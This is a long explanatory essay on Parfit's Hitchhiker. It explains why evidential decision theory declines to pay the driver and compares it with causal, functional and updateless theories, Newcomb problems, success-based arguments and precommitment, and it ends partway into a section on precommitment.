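# Why evidential decision theory is left in the desert in Parfit's Hitchhiker

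## What is Parfit's Hitchhiker, and what did Parfit conclude from it?

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what she believes and wants. A traveller is stranded in a desert. A driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him afterwards, but once she is safe she will gain nothing by paying. The driver is very good at predicting what people will do, so he will rescue a traveller who would pay once in town and leave behind one who wouldn't.

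The British philosopher Derek Parfit told the original story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Decision theorists now use it mostly to test rival rules of choice, such as evidential decision theory, which is roughly the rule that one should do whatever would be the best news to learn one had done. Parfit had a different purpose, and he concluded that the theory that leaves the traveller in the desert may still be true.

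### The breakdown at midnight

The opening chapter of Parfit's book concerns what he calls the Self-interest Theory. According to this theory of rationality, each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that her own life go as well as possible for her. It follows that she has most reason to do what is best for herself, and that she acts irrationally if she does what she believes will be worse for her.

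Parfit calls a person "never self-denying" if she never does what she believes will be worse for her. She need not be selfish or always calculating, and she may help a friend out of love, provided she does not believe that helping will be worse for her. Parfit wanted to show that such a person can have a worse life than she would have had with a different character, even if she never misjudges her own interests.

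Parfit's first example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared little enough to stop in time, she would find the work boring, which would be even worse for her. But the example relies on hedonism, the view that the best life for a person is the happiest one. Someone who thinks it good for Kate to get what she most wants can deny that her overwork is bad for her. Parfit needed another example for readers who are not hedonists, so he used the desert case.

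Parfit tells the story in the first person. His car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver near, a stranger. He offers a great reward for a rescue, but he cannot pay on the spot and can only promise to pay when they reach his home. He is also "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. And he knows that he is never self-denying.

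Once the traveller is home, paying the reward will be worse for her than keeping the money. She never does what she believes will be worse for her, so she will not pay. She knows her own character, so she already knows this at the roadside. Her promise is a lie, the stranger can tell, and he drives on. If she had been trustworthy, which for Parfit means disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for her, he would have taken her home.

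The argument depends largely on the traveller being transparent, that is, unable to lie convincingly. A traveller who could fake sincerity would do better still, since she would get the ride and keep the reward. Later in the chapter, Parfit rules this out by imagining that cheap and accurate lie detectors have made direct deception impossible for everyone. He regards this as a simplification and thinks the argument may apply to real life, because real people are transparent to some degree.

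An obvious objection is that the traveller could simply decide, at the roadside, to keep her promise. She would gain a great deal by doing so, because her promise would then be sincere and the stranger would believe it.

Parfit's answer is that you cannot decide to do what you know you will not do. The traveller knows that paying will be worse for her when the time comes and that she never does such things, so she cannot decide to pay. If she does manage to decide, it must be because she believes she will stop being never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that she would believe this only if it were true. But then the traveller who gets home is no longer never self-denying, and her rescue supports his point that it is better not to be like that.

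The answer seems right for the traveller as Parfit describes her, but it depends heavily on her certainty that she would break her promise. Someone who was only fairly sure of this might still be able to resolve to keep her promise. Later writers have mostly kept the assumption of self-knowledge, and they need it for the same reason.

### Why Parfit did not count this against the Self-interest Theory

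Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" in the hitchhiker's case, meaning that a person who tries to achieve the aims the theory sets for her will, on the whole, achieve them less well. He applies the label to particular people and periods, so the theory may be self-defeating for the hitchhiker but not for her neighbour.

Parfit separates two ways in which this can happen. A thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it, but whom the police keep catching, does badly by his own standards because he is bad at judging his interests. Parfit sets such cases aside, since the fault lies in the thief. The hitchhiker, by contrast, may never do anything that is worse for her than some other act open to her. She is harmed by her disposition and other people's knowledge of it, which is what "indirectly" means here. As Andrea Sauchelli explains in *Introduction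 to the Collection*, the opening essay of a volume on Parfit's book, a theory would be directly self-defeating if successfully following it were itself certain to set back the aims it gives a person.

Parfit denies that the Self-interest Theory refutes itself by leaving its followers stranded. According to the theory, being never self-denying is the supremely rational disposition, but it does not follow that everyone ought to have it. The aim is a life that goes well, and being rational matters only if it helps bring about such a life or is part of one. For the hitchhiker it does neither. By the theory's own standard, then, she has most reason to make herself trustworthy if she can, and she would be irrational not to. If she could have changed and did not, she is stranded because she failed to do what the theory requires. Parfit compares her to a patient whose doctor orders him to move to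 a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor cannot be blamed.

She may be unable to change her disposition because she cannot do anything she believes to be irrational. In that case, Parfit argues, self-interest gives her a reason to acquire a different belief about rationality, by hypnosis if necessary. If she can change neither her disposition nor her beliefs, believing the Self-interest Theory is bad for her. Parfit recognises this as a further question and postpones it to later in the chapter.

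On this defence, the Self-interest Theory requires the traveller to make herself into someone who will act irrationally. If she makes herself trustworthy, gets home and pays, the theory counts her payment as irrational, because she knows that it is worse for her. To show that this requirement is not absurd, Parfit offers a case that he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling.

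A robber breaks into a house and orders the owner to open the safe that holds his gold, threatening to shoot the owner's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could identify his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to prove he is serious. The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, says that he loves his children and invites the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. Since threats no longer work on the owner, the robber can only flee.

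While the drug lasts, the owner acts irrationally and may even hurt someone, but on any plausible theory it was rational for him to take it. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He uses the case to argue against the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive cannot be irrational. The case is a counterexample because it would be irrational for the owner to sober up while the robber is in the house, yet his drugged actions are still irrational.

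Applied to the hitchhiker, this reasoning implies that becoming trustworthy is rational but paying is irrational. The robbery does establish that an act can be irrational even when it was rational to become someone who would do it. It is less clear that this is true of the hitchhiker's payment. A woman who pays a debt she sincerely promised to pay does not look much like a man raving at a gunman, and the philosopher David Gauthier, whom Parfit credits with the point that trustworthiness is to one's advantage, held that keeping such a promise is itself rational.

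### The version decision theorists use now

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) used the case differently. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post about problems of choice that he could not yet solve, he grouped it with other puzzles in which somebody predicts the agent's choice. In his version, a traveller is running out of water and a driver asks for $100 from a cash machine in town. Both are perfectly selfish, and the driver is the psychologist Paul Ekman, who reads tiny movements of the face. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on a reference website, has the same face-reading driver but sets the price at $1,000. He asks the traveller whether she can honestly say that she will pay, and he may then ask whether she has really thought about what she will do in the city. According to the entry, one attraction of the case is that the driver has an ordinary motive for predicting her, unlike the mysterious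 beings who run most thought experiments of this kind.

The philosopher Preston Greene argued in *Rationality and Success* (2013) that earlier writers, including Parfit, had misdescribed transparency. On his account, these cases depend on somebody being able to reliably predict what the agent will do. If he is right, the agent's blush and tone of voice are only one possible basis for that prediction.

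The numbers now in common use come from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who propose their own theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He cannot enforce the agreement after they arrive, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The dollar figures measure how much she cares about each outcome, not only cash. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether she should pay once she has reached the city.

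Parfit asked a slightly different question. He wanted to know which disposition would be better for the traveller, and what follows for a theory of self-interest if that disposition is "irrational". The modern question concerns a single act at the cash machine, and it is applied to theories that don't assume selfishness. An agent can follow evidential decision theory while caring only about other people. Parfit did not discuss that theory in this passage, so it was later writers who claimed that its followers die in the desert.

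A page later, Parfit did give a rule for risky choices, which is that a person should seek the greatest expected benefit. She finds this by multiplying each possible benefit or loss by the chance that the act will produce it, then adding the benefits and subtracting the losses. With a nine in ten chance of gaining some benefit B, and a one in ten chance of losing something worth twice as much, the expected benefit is 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B. The word "produce" suggests that Parfit was thinking of what an act causes, a point that he doesn't discuss there but that decision theorists have treated as important.

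### Expected utility, and two ways to work it out

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, lightly adapted, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A & S)

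where the sum runs over the states S that the world might be in. A student who wonders whether to revise for an exam should weigh passing by its probability if she revises, and then by its probability if she does not. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the formula. They disagree about the little word "if".

In evidential decision theory (EDT), P(S if A) is the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), the probability of the state S given that the agent does A. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it. In causal decision theory (CDT), the "if" is causal, so a good state counts in favor of an act only to the extent that the act would help bring it about. The agent should choose the act she can expect to cause the best results.

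The two readings usually agree, because when an act is evidence for a good outcome, it is usually because the act helps cause that outcome. Studying for an exam is evidence that a student will pass because it helps the student pass. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

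Newcomb's problem is a choice in which that gap matters. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

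| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT takes only box B, because she judges each choice by what it would indicate about that box's contents. If she takes only box B, the probability that it is full is 0.99, so her expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the probability that box B is full is only 0.01, so her expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

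A follower of CDT replies that the money is already in box B or it isn't. Her choice has no influence on the probability p that box B is full, so she uses the same p for both acts. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. She takes both boxes, and because the predictor foresaw this, she usually leaves with $1,000.

Followers of EDT get rich in Newcomb's problem because they choose while box B is shut. Their choice can be evidence about what is inside only while they don't know what it is. The traveller at the cash machine can already see that she is in the city, so paying would give her no further evidence that she was rescued. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a follower of either EDT or causal decision theory would keep the $1,000, even though the driver is also 99% accurate.

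## Why does evidential decision theory refuse to pay?

Yudkowsky and Soares write the evidential rule as a formula with a separate place for what the agent has already seen. An agent who has made the observation x should choose the act a with the highest value of

E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

Here V is the utility she ends up with, OBS is what she has observed, and ACT is what she does. For each act, she calculates E, the expected value of V given everything to the right of the bar, which means given both what she has observed and that she performs the act.

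At the cash machine, the traveller has observed that she is in the city. Let dying in the desert count as $0, so that a rescue is worth $1,000,000 and a rescue followed by payment is worth $999,000. Then

E(V | OBS = in the city, ACT = pay) = $999,000

E(V | OBS = in the city, ACT = refuse) = $1,000,000

She refuses because refusing is worth $1,000 more than paying. The driver's 99% accuracy isn't part of either calculation. It affected her chance of being rescued, but she already knows that she was.

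### What changes when she sees the city

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the same rule leads an agent to leave $1,000 behind, because she can't see into box B.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain the difference with diagrams in which arrows connect the agent's act, the prediction and the payoff. The agent's act is evidence about her decision rule, which determines how she will act in a given situation. Her decision rule is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and the payoff depends on that prediction. But her act can be evidence about the prediction only while she doesn't know it. Once she has seen the prediction, her act affects her expected payoff only through the $1,000 she pays or keeps.

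When the traveller sees the city, she learns that the driver predicted she would pay. If she then refuses at the cash machine, she learns that he misjudged her, but his mistake does her no harm. The probability that he rescued her is 1 whether she pays or refuses, so paying gives her no further evidence of a good outcome.

A follower of CDT also refuses and arrives at the same two figures, but she refuses because paying now cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. She would reason the same way if she didn't yet know whether she had been rescued, which is why she takes both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A follower of EDT refuses only because she already knows that she has been rescued.

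### Back at the roadside

Like the traveller in Parfit's own story, a follower of EDT knows at the roadside that she will refuse to pay. At the cash machine she will know she is in the city, compare $999,000 if she pays with $1,000,000 if she doesn't, and refuse. She therefore cannot honestly promise to pay. If she promises anyway, the driver has a 99% chance of catching the lie, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

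Parfit's reply to the idea that the traveller could simply decide to pay resembles a point made in work on planning. Everitt, Leike and Hutter's *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) is about agents who make a series of choices. Such an agent is "time inconsistent" if she plans an act and then changes her mind, even though events have gone as she supposed. Everitt, Leike and Hutter regard this as bad planning, because the agent has wrongly predicted her own acts. They avoid it by working out the value of each choice from the choices that will follow it. A traveller who plans this way cannot count on herself to pay later.

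Everitt and colleagues also find two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. An agent can treat only her next act as evidence, or she can treat her whole future plan as evidence. The traveller refuses to pay under both, even though the second looks more promising because the driver is trying to find out what she plans to do. By the time she reaches the cash machine, she has only one choice left, so the two versions give the same answer, and both take her past observations as given.

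### The same rule without the observation

Suppose instead that the traveller evaluates policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make. The two that matter here are "pay if I reach the city" and "refuse if I reach the city". She uses the probabilities she had before the driver decided, and she assumes that he is right 99% of the time about either policy.

Policy of paying: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

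Policy of refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Now she should pay. The rule is still evidential, because she treats her policy as evidence about what the driver predicted, without claiming that it caused his prediction. On these figures, the policy of paying is better as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time.

Unlike the first calculation, this one drops the observation and compares policies instead of acts. The traveller needs both changes. If she drops the observation but still compares acts, she gets the old answer, because she can refuse to pay only if the driver has already taken her to the city. If she compares policies but keeps the observation, she also gets the old answer, because she is safe under either policy. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates policies without conditioning on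 what the agent has observed, and "updateful" if it evaluates acts after conditioning on it. EDT in its usual form is updateful.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that paying the driver is "precisely equivalent" to a choice in the transparent Newcomb problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher. In this problem, the agent can see inside both boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only box B. If a follower of EDT sees both boxes full, she compares $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, and takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so followers of EDT nearly always find box B empty.

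| | Parfit's Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor foresees | Whether she will pay on finding herself in the city | Whether she will leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full |
| What a favourable prediction brings | A rescue worth $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 in box B |
| What she sees before choosing | The city | Two full boxes |
| What she can give up | $1,000 from a cash machine | $1,000 in box A |
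| What follows an unfavourable prediction | She dies in the desert | She sees an empty box B and can still take $1,000 |

The cases differ only in the last row, where an agent who finds box B empty still has a choice and a traveller left in the desert does not. But the agent's choice is easy, and if we assume that she takes the $1,000, every outcome with the boxes is worth $1,000 more than the matching outcome in the desert. Adding the same amount to every outcome can't change which policy is best. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings at $990,010 for an agent who has bound herself to leave box A behind when box B is full, and at $11,000 for one who would take both. These are each $1,000 more than the traveller's $989,010 and $10,000.

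The equivalence also depends on what the predictor predicts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a demon who fills a box if she has predicted that the participant will take only that box, whatever the participant may see. A contrary participant could then take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, so any prediction would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by having the predictor foresee only how the agent would respond to a full box. The driver's prediction is already like this, since he only needs to know what the traveller would do in the city.

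The boxes also provide a good test of whether updating causes the refusal. MacDermott and colleagues compare updateful and updateless versions of EDT, CDT, and functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. With transparent boxes, the agent takes both under all three updateful theories and only box B under all three updateless ones. It makes no difference whether the theory is evidential or causal. Since the hitchhiker's choice has the same structure, this is strong evidence that she refuses because she updates on being in the city.

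According to Yudkowsky and Soares, many people feel that the traveller should pay, but the most common view of the transparent boxes is that the agent should take both. This difference is strange if the two cases are equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that framing may explain it, because the story about the boxes makes the money in the second box vivid, while the hitchhiker's story does the same for death in the desert. The hitchhiker's case also has moral overtones, since a traveller who refuses to pay is betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing don't deserve much trust.

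The point about vividness is plausible, but the moral overtones may change the decision problem itself. A reader who thinks the traveller would hate to betray her rescuer has, in effect, given her different utilities. If avoiding the betrayal is worth more than $1,000 to her, even the updateful calculation favours paying, and the reader can consistently say that she should pay and that the agent should take both boxes. A fairer comparison with the boxes would be a desert case in which the traveller has to burn the money and has made no promise to anyone.

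Opinion about the boxes is also more mixed than the contrast suggests. Schwarz thinks it rational to take both, because doing so guarantees the agent $1,000 more. But when he taught the ordinary Newcomb problem to undergraduates, many who favoured taking one box agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied to transparent boxes. He found that few of them were reasoning as followers of EDT. This was only one class, but it suggests that some people who would take one box are thinking about policies.

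### What if the driver never makes a mistake?

The refusal depends on the driver being fallible. The conditional probability P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together, divided by the probability of A. If the driver never errs, the probability that the traveller is in the city and refuses to pay is zero. The expected value of refusing is then undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

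Yudkowsky and Soares deal with such cases by adding a condition to their formula that the agent does not consider acts with probability 0. With an infallible driver, paying is the only act left, so the traveller pays. She can foresee this at the roadside, so her promise is honest and the driver takes her to town.

If the driver makes one mistake in a million, refusing in the city is still worth $1,000,000 and paying is worth $999,000. The traveller would therefore refuse, so the driver will almost certainly leave her behind. If he makes no mistakes at all, she pays, even though she has found no new advantage in paying.

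The online essay *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* gives an example in which the driver is only slightly fallible. Someone draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up any traveller when the number is 1 but otherwise predicts perfectly. Even this small chance of error means that a traveller who never pays could find herself in town, so we can sensibly ask what she should do there. With a perfect driver, it is a contradiction to suppose that she is in town. To avoid this problem, the essay asks how she would respond to the input "you are in town", even if no traveller like her could ever receive it. This is a question about her policy, and it doesn't require supposing an event with zero probability, because a person can have a policy of refusing and never reach town. With a perfect driver, the policy of paying is worth $999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth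 nothing.

Another response is to require that the agent always give each act a nonzero probability. Everitt and colleagues require this of their agents, since an agent cannot deliberate about an act that she can't condition on. But then the traveller can't be certain that the driver is infallible, so she goes back to refusing to pay.

But Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that adding uncertainty is only a partial remedy. They describe an agent who will almost certainly choose badly, and will choose well only if hit by cosmic rays. Choosing well is then evidence of damage, which can make the good choice look worse. The traveller's decision could similarly depend on what refusing is evidence of. If refusing would be a sign that the driver had misread her, she refuses, as in the standard case. If it would instead be a sign that he had read her correctly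 and her brain had since gone wrong, she would pay if the expected harm from the fault came to more than $1,000.

The traveller's beliefs about herself matter in a similar way. If she is certain that she will pay, she gives refusing probability 0 even when the driver is fallible, and she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that extreme prior beliefs can make a follower of EDT do anything. The usual argument avoids this problem because it requires only near-certainty. A traveller who is almost sure that she will refuse cannot honestly promise to pay, but she can still compare the two acts when she reaches the city.

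She must also be sure that the city she sees is real. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, another online essay, considers a predictor who simulates the agent, so an agent who sees two full boxes might be in the simulation. If the traveller were in that position and cared about the real traveller in the desert, paying would be evidence that the real traveller will be rescued. With the hitchhiker's numbers, she should pay if she thinks the chance that she is simulated is more than about one in a thousand. But if the driver only reads faces, she has no reason to think she is simulated.

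## Does being left in the desert count against evidential decision theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that being left in the desert counts against EDT. Their "argument from utility" is that people who would leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem, or pay the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, end up better off than followers of EDT and CDT. They imagine a parent who hides the decision theory textbooks so that a daughter won't learn the correct theory and do worse, and they think it would be strange if the correct theory had this effect.

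The charge is awkward for evidentialists because they make the same one against CDT, under the name "why ain'cha rich?". In Newcomb's problem, anyone can work out beforehand that taking only box B has the higher average return. *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* (Ahmed and Price 2011) calls this the best-known argument for EDT. But *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) points out that followers of EDT also tend to end up poor when the boxes are transparent. Followers of some third theory could then raise the same objection against both CDT and EDT.

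### Comparing the right travellers

Suppose the driver meets 1,000 travellers who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, and correctly predicts what 99% of each group would do.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the roadside | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number he rescues | 990 | 10 |
| Average among those he rescues | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average over the whole group | $989,010 | $10,000 |

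The last row gives the argument from utility. An evidentialist can reply with the row above it, because she thinks a fair test compares only people who have the same evidence when they choose. Everyone at the cash machine knows they are safe, and among those people the refusers are $1,000 better off. The 990 refusers who died in the desert never faced the choice, so their deaths aren't evidence that they would have chosen badly.

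This reply does not undermine her argument against CDT. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, box B is shut when people choose, so they all have the same evidence, and those who take one box average $979,000 more. Greene, who is not defending EDT, describes an experiment that would support this pair of verdicts. The experimenter varies the act and holds fixed only what the act gives no evidence about, so the prediction can vary with the act while box B is shut, but not once the agent has seen inside.

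A follower of CDT will want a stricter comparison. *Riches and Rationality*, by Gallow, presents the dispute as a conversation in which Chloe, who takes both boxes, objects that her opponent is comparing people who had different opportunities. If we compare only people who faced the same contents in box B, those who take both boxes are always $1,000 ahead, even when the box is shut. The evidentialist therefore has to explain why we should compare people with the same evidence even if their actual circumstances differ. She can say that a person has to choose by what she knows, and she doesn't know what is in a shut box. This is sensible, but someone who thinks the traveller should pay will deny that seeing the city ought to change the traveller's choice. The two sides disagree about which travellers to compare because they already disagree about how a person should choose.

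Frank Arntzenius (2007) tried to show in *No Regrets* that followers of EDT can end up poorer than followers of CDT. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an oracle tells the bettor whether she will win it. If a follower of EDT hears that she will win, she backs the Red Sox because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still backs the Red Sox because she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always backs the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents. Schwarz notes that followers of CDT consistently do better than followers of EDT if the bet is offered regularly.

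People who back the Red Sox do better than other bettors who heard the same message, but worse overall because 90% of them hear that they will lose. Similarly, among travellers who reach the city, those who refuse to pay do better than those who pay, but refusers do worse overall because so few of them get there. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. The natural alternative is to compare bettors who have heard the same message, which is also how the evidentialist wants to compare travellers. They also argue that his example is subtly incoherent. One might suspect this because a bettor who hears that she will lose, and who intends to back the Red Sox, can infer that the Yankees will win. She should then switch to the Yankees, but then she would win, contrary to the message. The desert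 case doesn't have this problem, since a traveller who refuses to pay merely learns that a fallible driver misjudged her. So only the objection about populations helps EDT in the desert case.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories, someone can find a case in which the first does better on average and another in which the second does. He also gives a case with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. If he is right, Parfit's Hitchhiker alone is weak evidence against EDT, and Newcomb's problem alone is equally weak evidence for it.

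### Judging a theory by its success

Greene thinks we can still use success to decide between theories if we measure it carefully. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist who gives patients different treatments and records how they do. The decision theorist runs thought experiments instead, and she has to choose what to vary. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes does better. If she varies the theory that people use to make decisions, the theories that recommend taking one box do better, whether box B is open or shut.

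Greene prefers to vary the theory. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from reaching her goals, but he finds it odd to think of her rationality as one more obstacle. His experiments therefore assume that people have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation. He also excludes any set-up that rewards or punishes people for the theory they use. This rules out Schwarz's example, in which the host of a dinner offers a five-star menu to people who have endorsed CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to people who have endorsed EDT. The dinner is obviously no evidence about which theory is right. The driver, unlike this host, would rescue a follower of EDT if he thought she would pay.

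Greene's method suits Parfit's Hitchhiker better than it suits some versions of Newcomb's problem. He starts each experiment when a person can adopt a theory and counts only what follows from her adopting it. If a Newcomb predictor made his prediction before she was born, her theory can't have influenced it. But the driver in the desert reads her face at the roadside, and her face depends on how she already makes decisions.

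Success in this sense depends on which problems people meet. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) makes this point about the beloved daughter in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He says that if he knew what was in the opaque boxes and his daughter didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. In a world where people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. Greene's rules exclude the burnings, but Greene too suspects that no theory does best in every fair experiment.

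Schwarz prefers to test a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. By that test, someone who refuses to pay at the cash machine does better than someone who pays. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents often do better on average across a population if they would pay, and he admits that he can't prove his test is better.

Schwarz's test seems to leave out too much to be a good way of deciding which theory to live by. It ignores 99% of the refusers, and they are missing because they are refusers. A scientist would make a similar mistake by testing a drug only on the patients who survived taking it. But the traveller at the cash machine is deciding whether to hand over $1,000, not which theory to live by.

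### Acts and dispositions

MacAskill builds his defence of the standard theories on this difference. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she plays better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, MacAskill takes EDT and CDT to be standards for judging acts, which need not be good procedures for making decisions. If he is right, the fact that people who follow some other procedure end up richer doesn't show that either standard is wrong.

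He suggests that we can judge acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own expected utility. He prefers to do this with CDT, but an evidentialist can do it too. She can say that the traveller should want to be disposed to pay, but that refusing is still the better act at the cash machine. Parfit similarly argued that a theory can make its followers worse off without failing in its own terms.

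The two verdicts are consistent, but the traveller can't follow both, because someone with the disposition to pay will pay. An evidentialist can accept this. At the roadside, the evidentialist would advise the traveller to become a payer if she can, and in the city, to keep the money if she still can. But the evidentialist can't claim that a single traveller is likely to benefit from both pieces of advice, because the driver is looking for people who will ignore the second.

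The researcher Abram Demski questions this separation. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, he argues that every decision problem should come with a definite account of how people get into it, and that we should judge them by how they handle the whole arrangement. In the desert case, that includes the roadside. A follower of EDT who went through it all a hundred times would reach the cash machine about once, so a problem that begins there leaves out the other ninety-nine times.

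Another answer is based on what unifies one agent's decisions over time. They normally serve the same purposes, and good advice shouldn't set them against each other. But the traveller at the roadside wants her later self to pay, and would give something up to ensure it, while her later self wants to keep the money.

This is a real conflict, but it isn't clear that the traveller in the city should resolve it by paying, since neither policy is better from both points of view. The appeal to unity gives her a reason to pay only if she still cares about what might have happened in the desert, even though she knows what did happen. If she cares only about how things actually turn out, she can accept that her earlier self wanted something else and still refuse.

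### Inside the driver's prediction

Another defence of EDT is that its followers would pay if the driver predicted their choice by simulating them, because a traveller who sees the city might then be the simulated one. Let q be her credence, or degree of belief, that she is in the simulation.

Assume that she cares what happens to the real traveller, and that the prediction settles whether the driver rescues the real traveller. Assume also that the two travellers reason alike, and so act alike. If she pays, the real traveller gets home and pays, whichever of them she is. If she refuses inside the prediction, the real traveller dies. If she refuses outside it, she keeps her life and her money.

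Pay: q × $999,000 + (1 − q) × $999,000 = $999,000

Refuse: q × $0 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000

Paying is better when $999,000 is more than (1 − q) × $1,000,000, that is, when q is more than 0.1%. A follower of CDT who makes the same assumptions gets almost the same threshold, because if she is inside the prediction, her act would cause the rescue.

The result doesn't depend much on whether the prediction always determines the rescue. If the driver follows his simulation only half the time, and otherwise decides for reasons unrelated to her, the threshold rises to about 0.2%. If he follows it one time in a hundred, the threshold rises to roughly 10%.

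If she cares only about herself and not about the real traveller, her choice may depend on which theory she follows. A follower of CDT would refuse, because nothing she does inside the simulation can benefit her if the driver ends it once he has his answer. A follower of EDT would also consider that her act is evidence about which traveller she is.

Suppose that the driver runs one simulation of each of the 2,000 travellers in the earlier example. Then 1,000 simulated payers and 990 real ones see the city, as do 1,000 simulated refusers and only 10 real ones. If a traveller who sees the city thinks she is equally likely to be any of the travellers who see it and act as she does, paying gives her about a 50% chance of being real, and refusing gives her about a 1% chance. If being simulated is worth nothing to her, she expects about $497,000 from paying and $9,900 from refusing, so she pays.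 EDT can therefore recommend paying even if she cares only about herself, though it is controversial whether she should think of herself as a random member of such a group.

A more basic weakness is that the defence needs a traveller who doubts where she is, and a driver who only reads faces gives her no reason to. Even a driver who vividly imagines her at the cash machine may not create anyone with experiences, in which case she can infer that she is real from seeing anything at all. The usual case also stipulates that she knows she has arrived. So the defence shows that a follower of EDT would pay some drivers, but not that she would pay when she knows she is safe.

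### Repeated dealings and honesty

If the traveller expects to cross the desert again, a follower of EDT may have an ordinary reason to pay. Suppose a later rescue would also be worth $1,000,000 to her. Paying now is worthwhile if it raises her chance of that rescue by more than 0.1 percentage points. Paying could give her a good reputation. It could also be evidence that she will be willing to pay next time, and the next driver would see that willingness in her face.

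This reason to pay disappears if she knows which trip will be her last. On that trip she has nothing to gain by paying, so the driver will probably leave her behind whether or not she paid before. Paying on the second-to-last trip therefore gains her nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trip.

She may also dislike breaking promises. Schwarz suggests that someone who wanted to design successful agents could change what the agents care about rather than their decision theory. He would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to other people, and he notes that a vengeful one would rarely face blackmail. The same approach works for EDT, since a traveller who minds breaking her promise as much as losing $5,000 would pay the $1,000 and could honestly promise to.

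But both of these travellers face a different problem from the original one, in which paying would leave the traveller exactly $1,000 worse off than refusing. The driver can also bring the original problem back by raising his price. If he asks the honest traveller for $10,000, then once she is in town, paying is worth $990,000 to her and refusing is worth $995,000. She would refuse, so he will probably leave her behind. Yet at the roadside, the policy of paying is worth $980,100 to her, and the policy of refusing is worth $9,950.

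## Should the hitchhiker act on the plan she would have committed to?

At the roadside, a follower of EDT wants her later self to pay, so she would welcome a precommitment, a step that binds her to a later act. Suppose she can phone her bank and order it to send the driver $1,000 when she reaches the city, with no way to cancel. If the driver is still right 99% of the time, giving the order is worth $989,010 to her and not giving it is worth $10,000. She would give the order even if the bank charged her $979,000 to do so.

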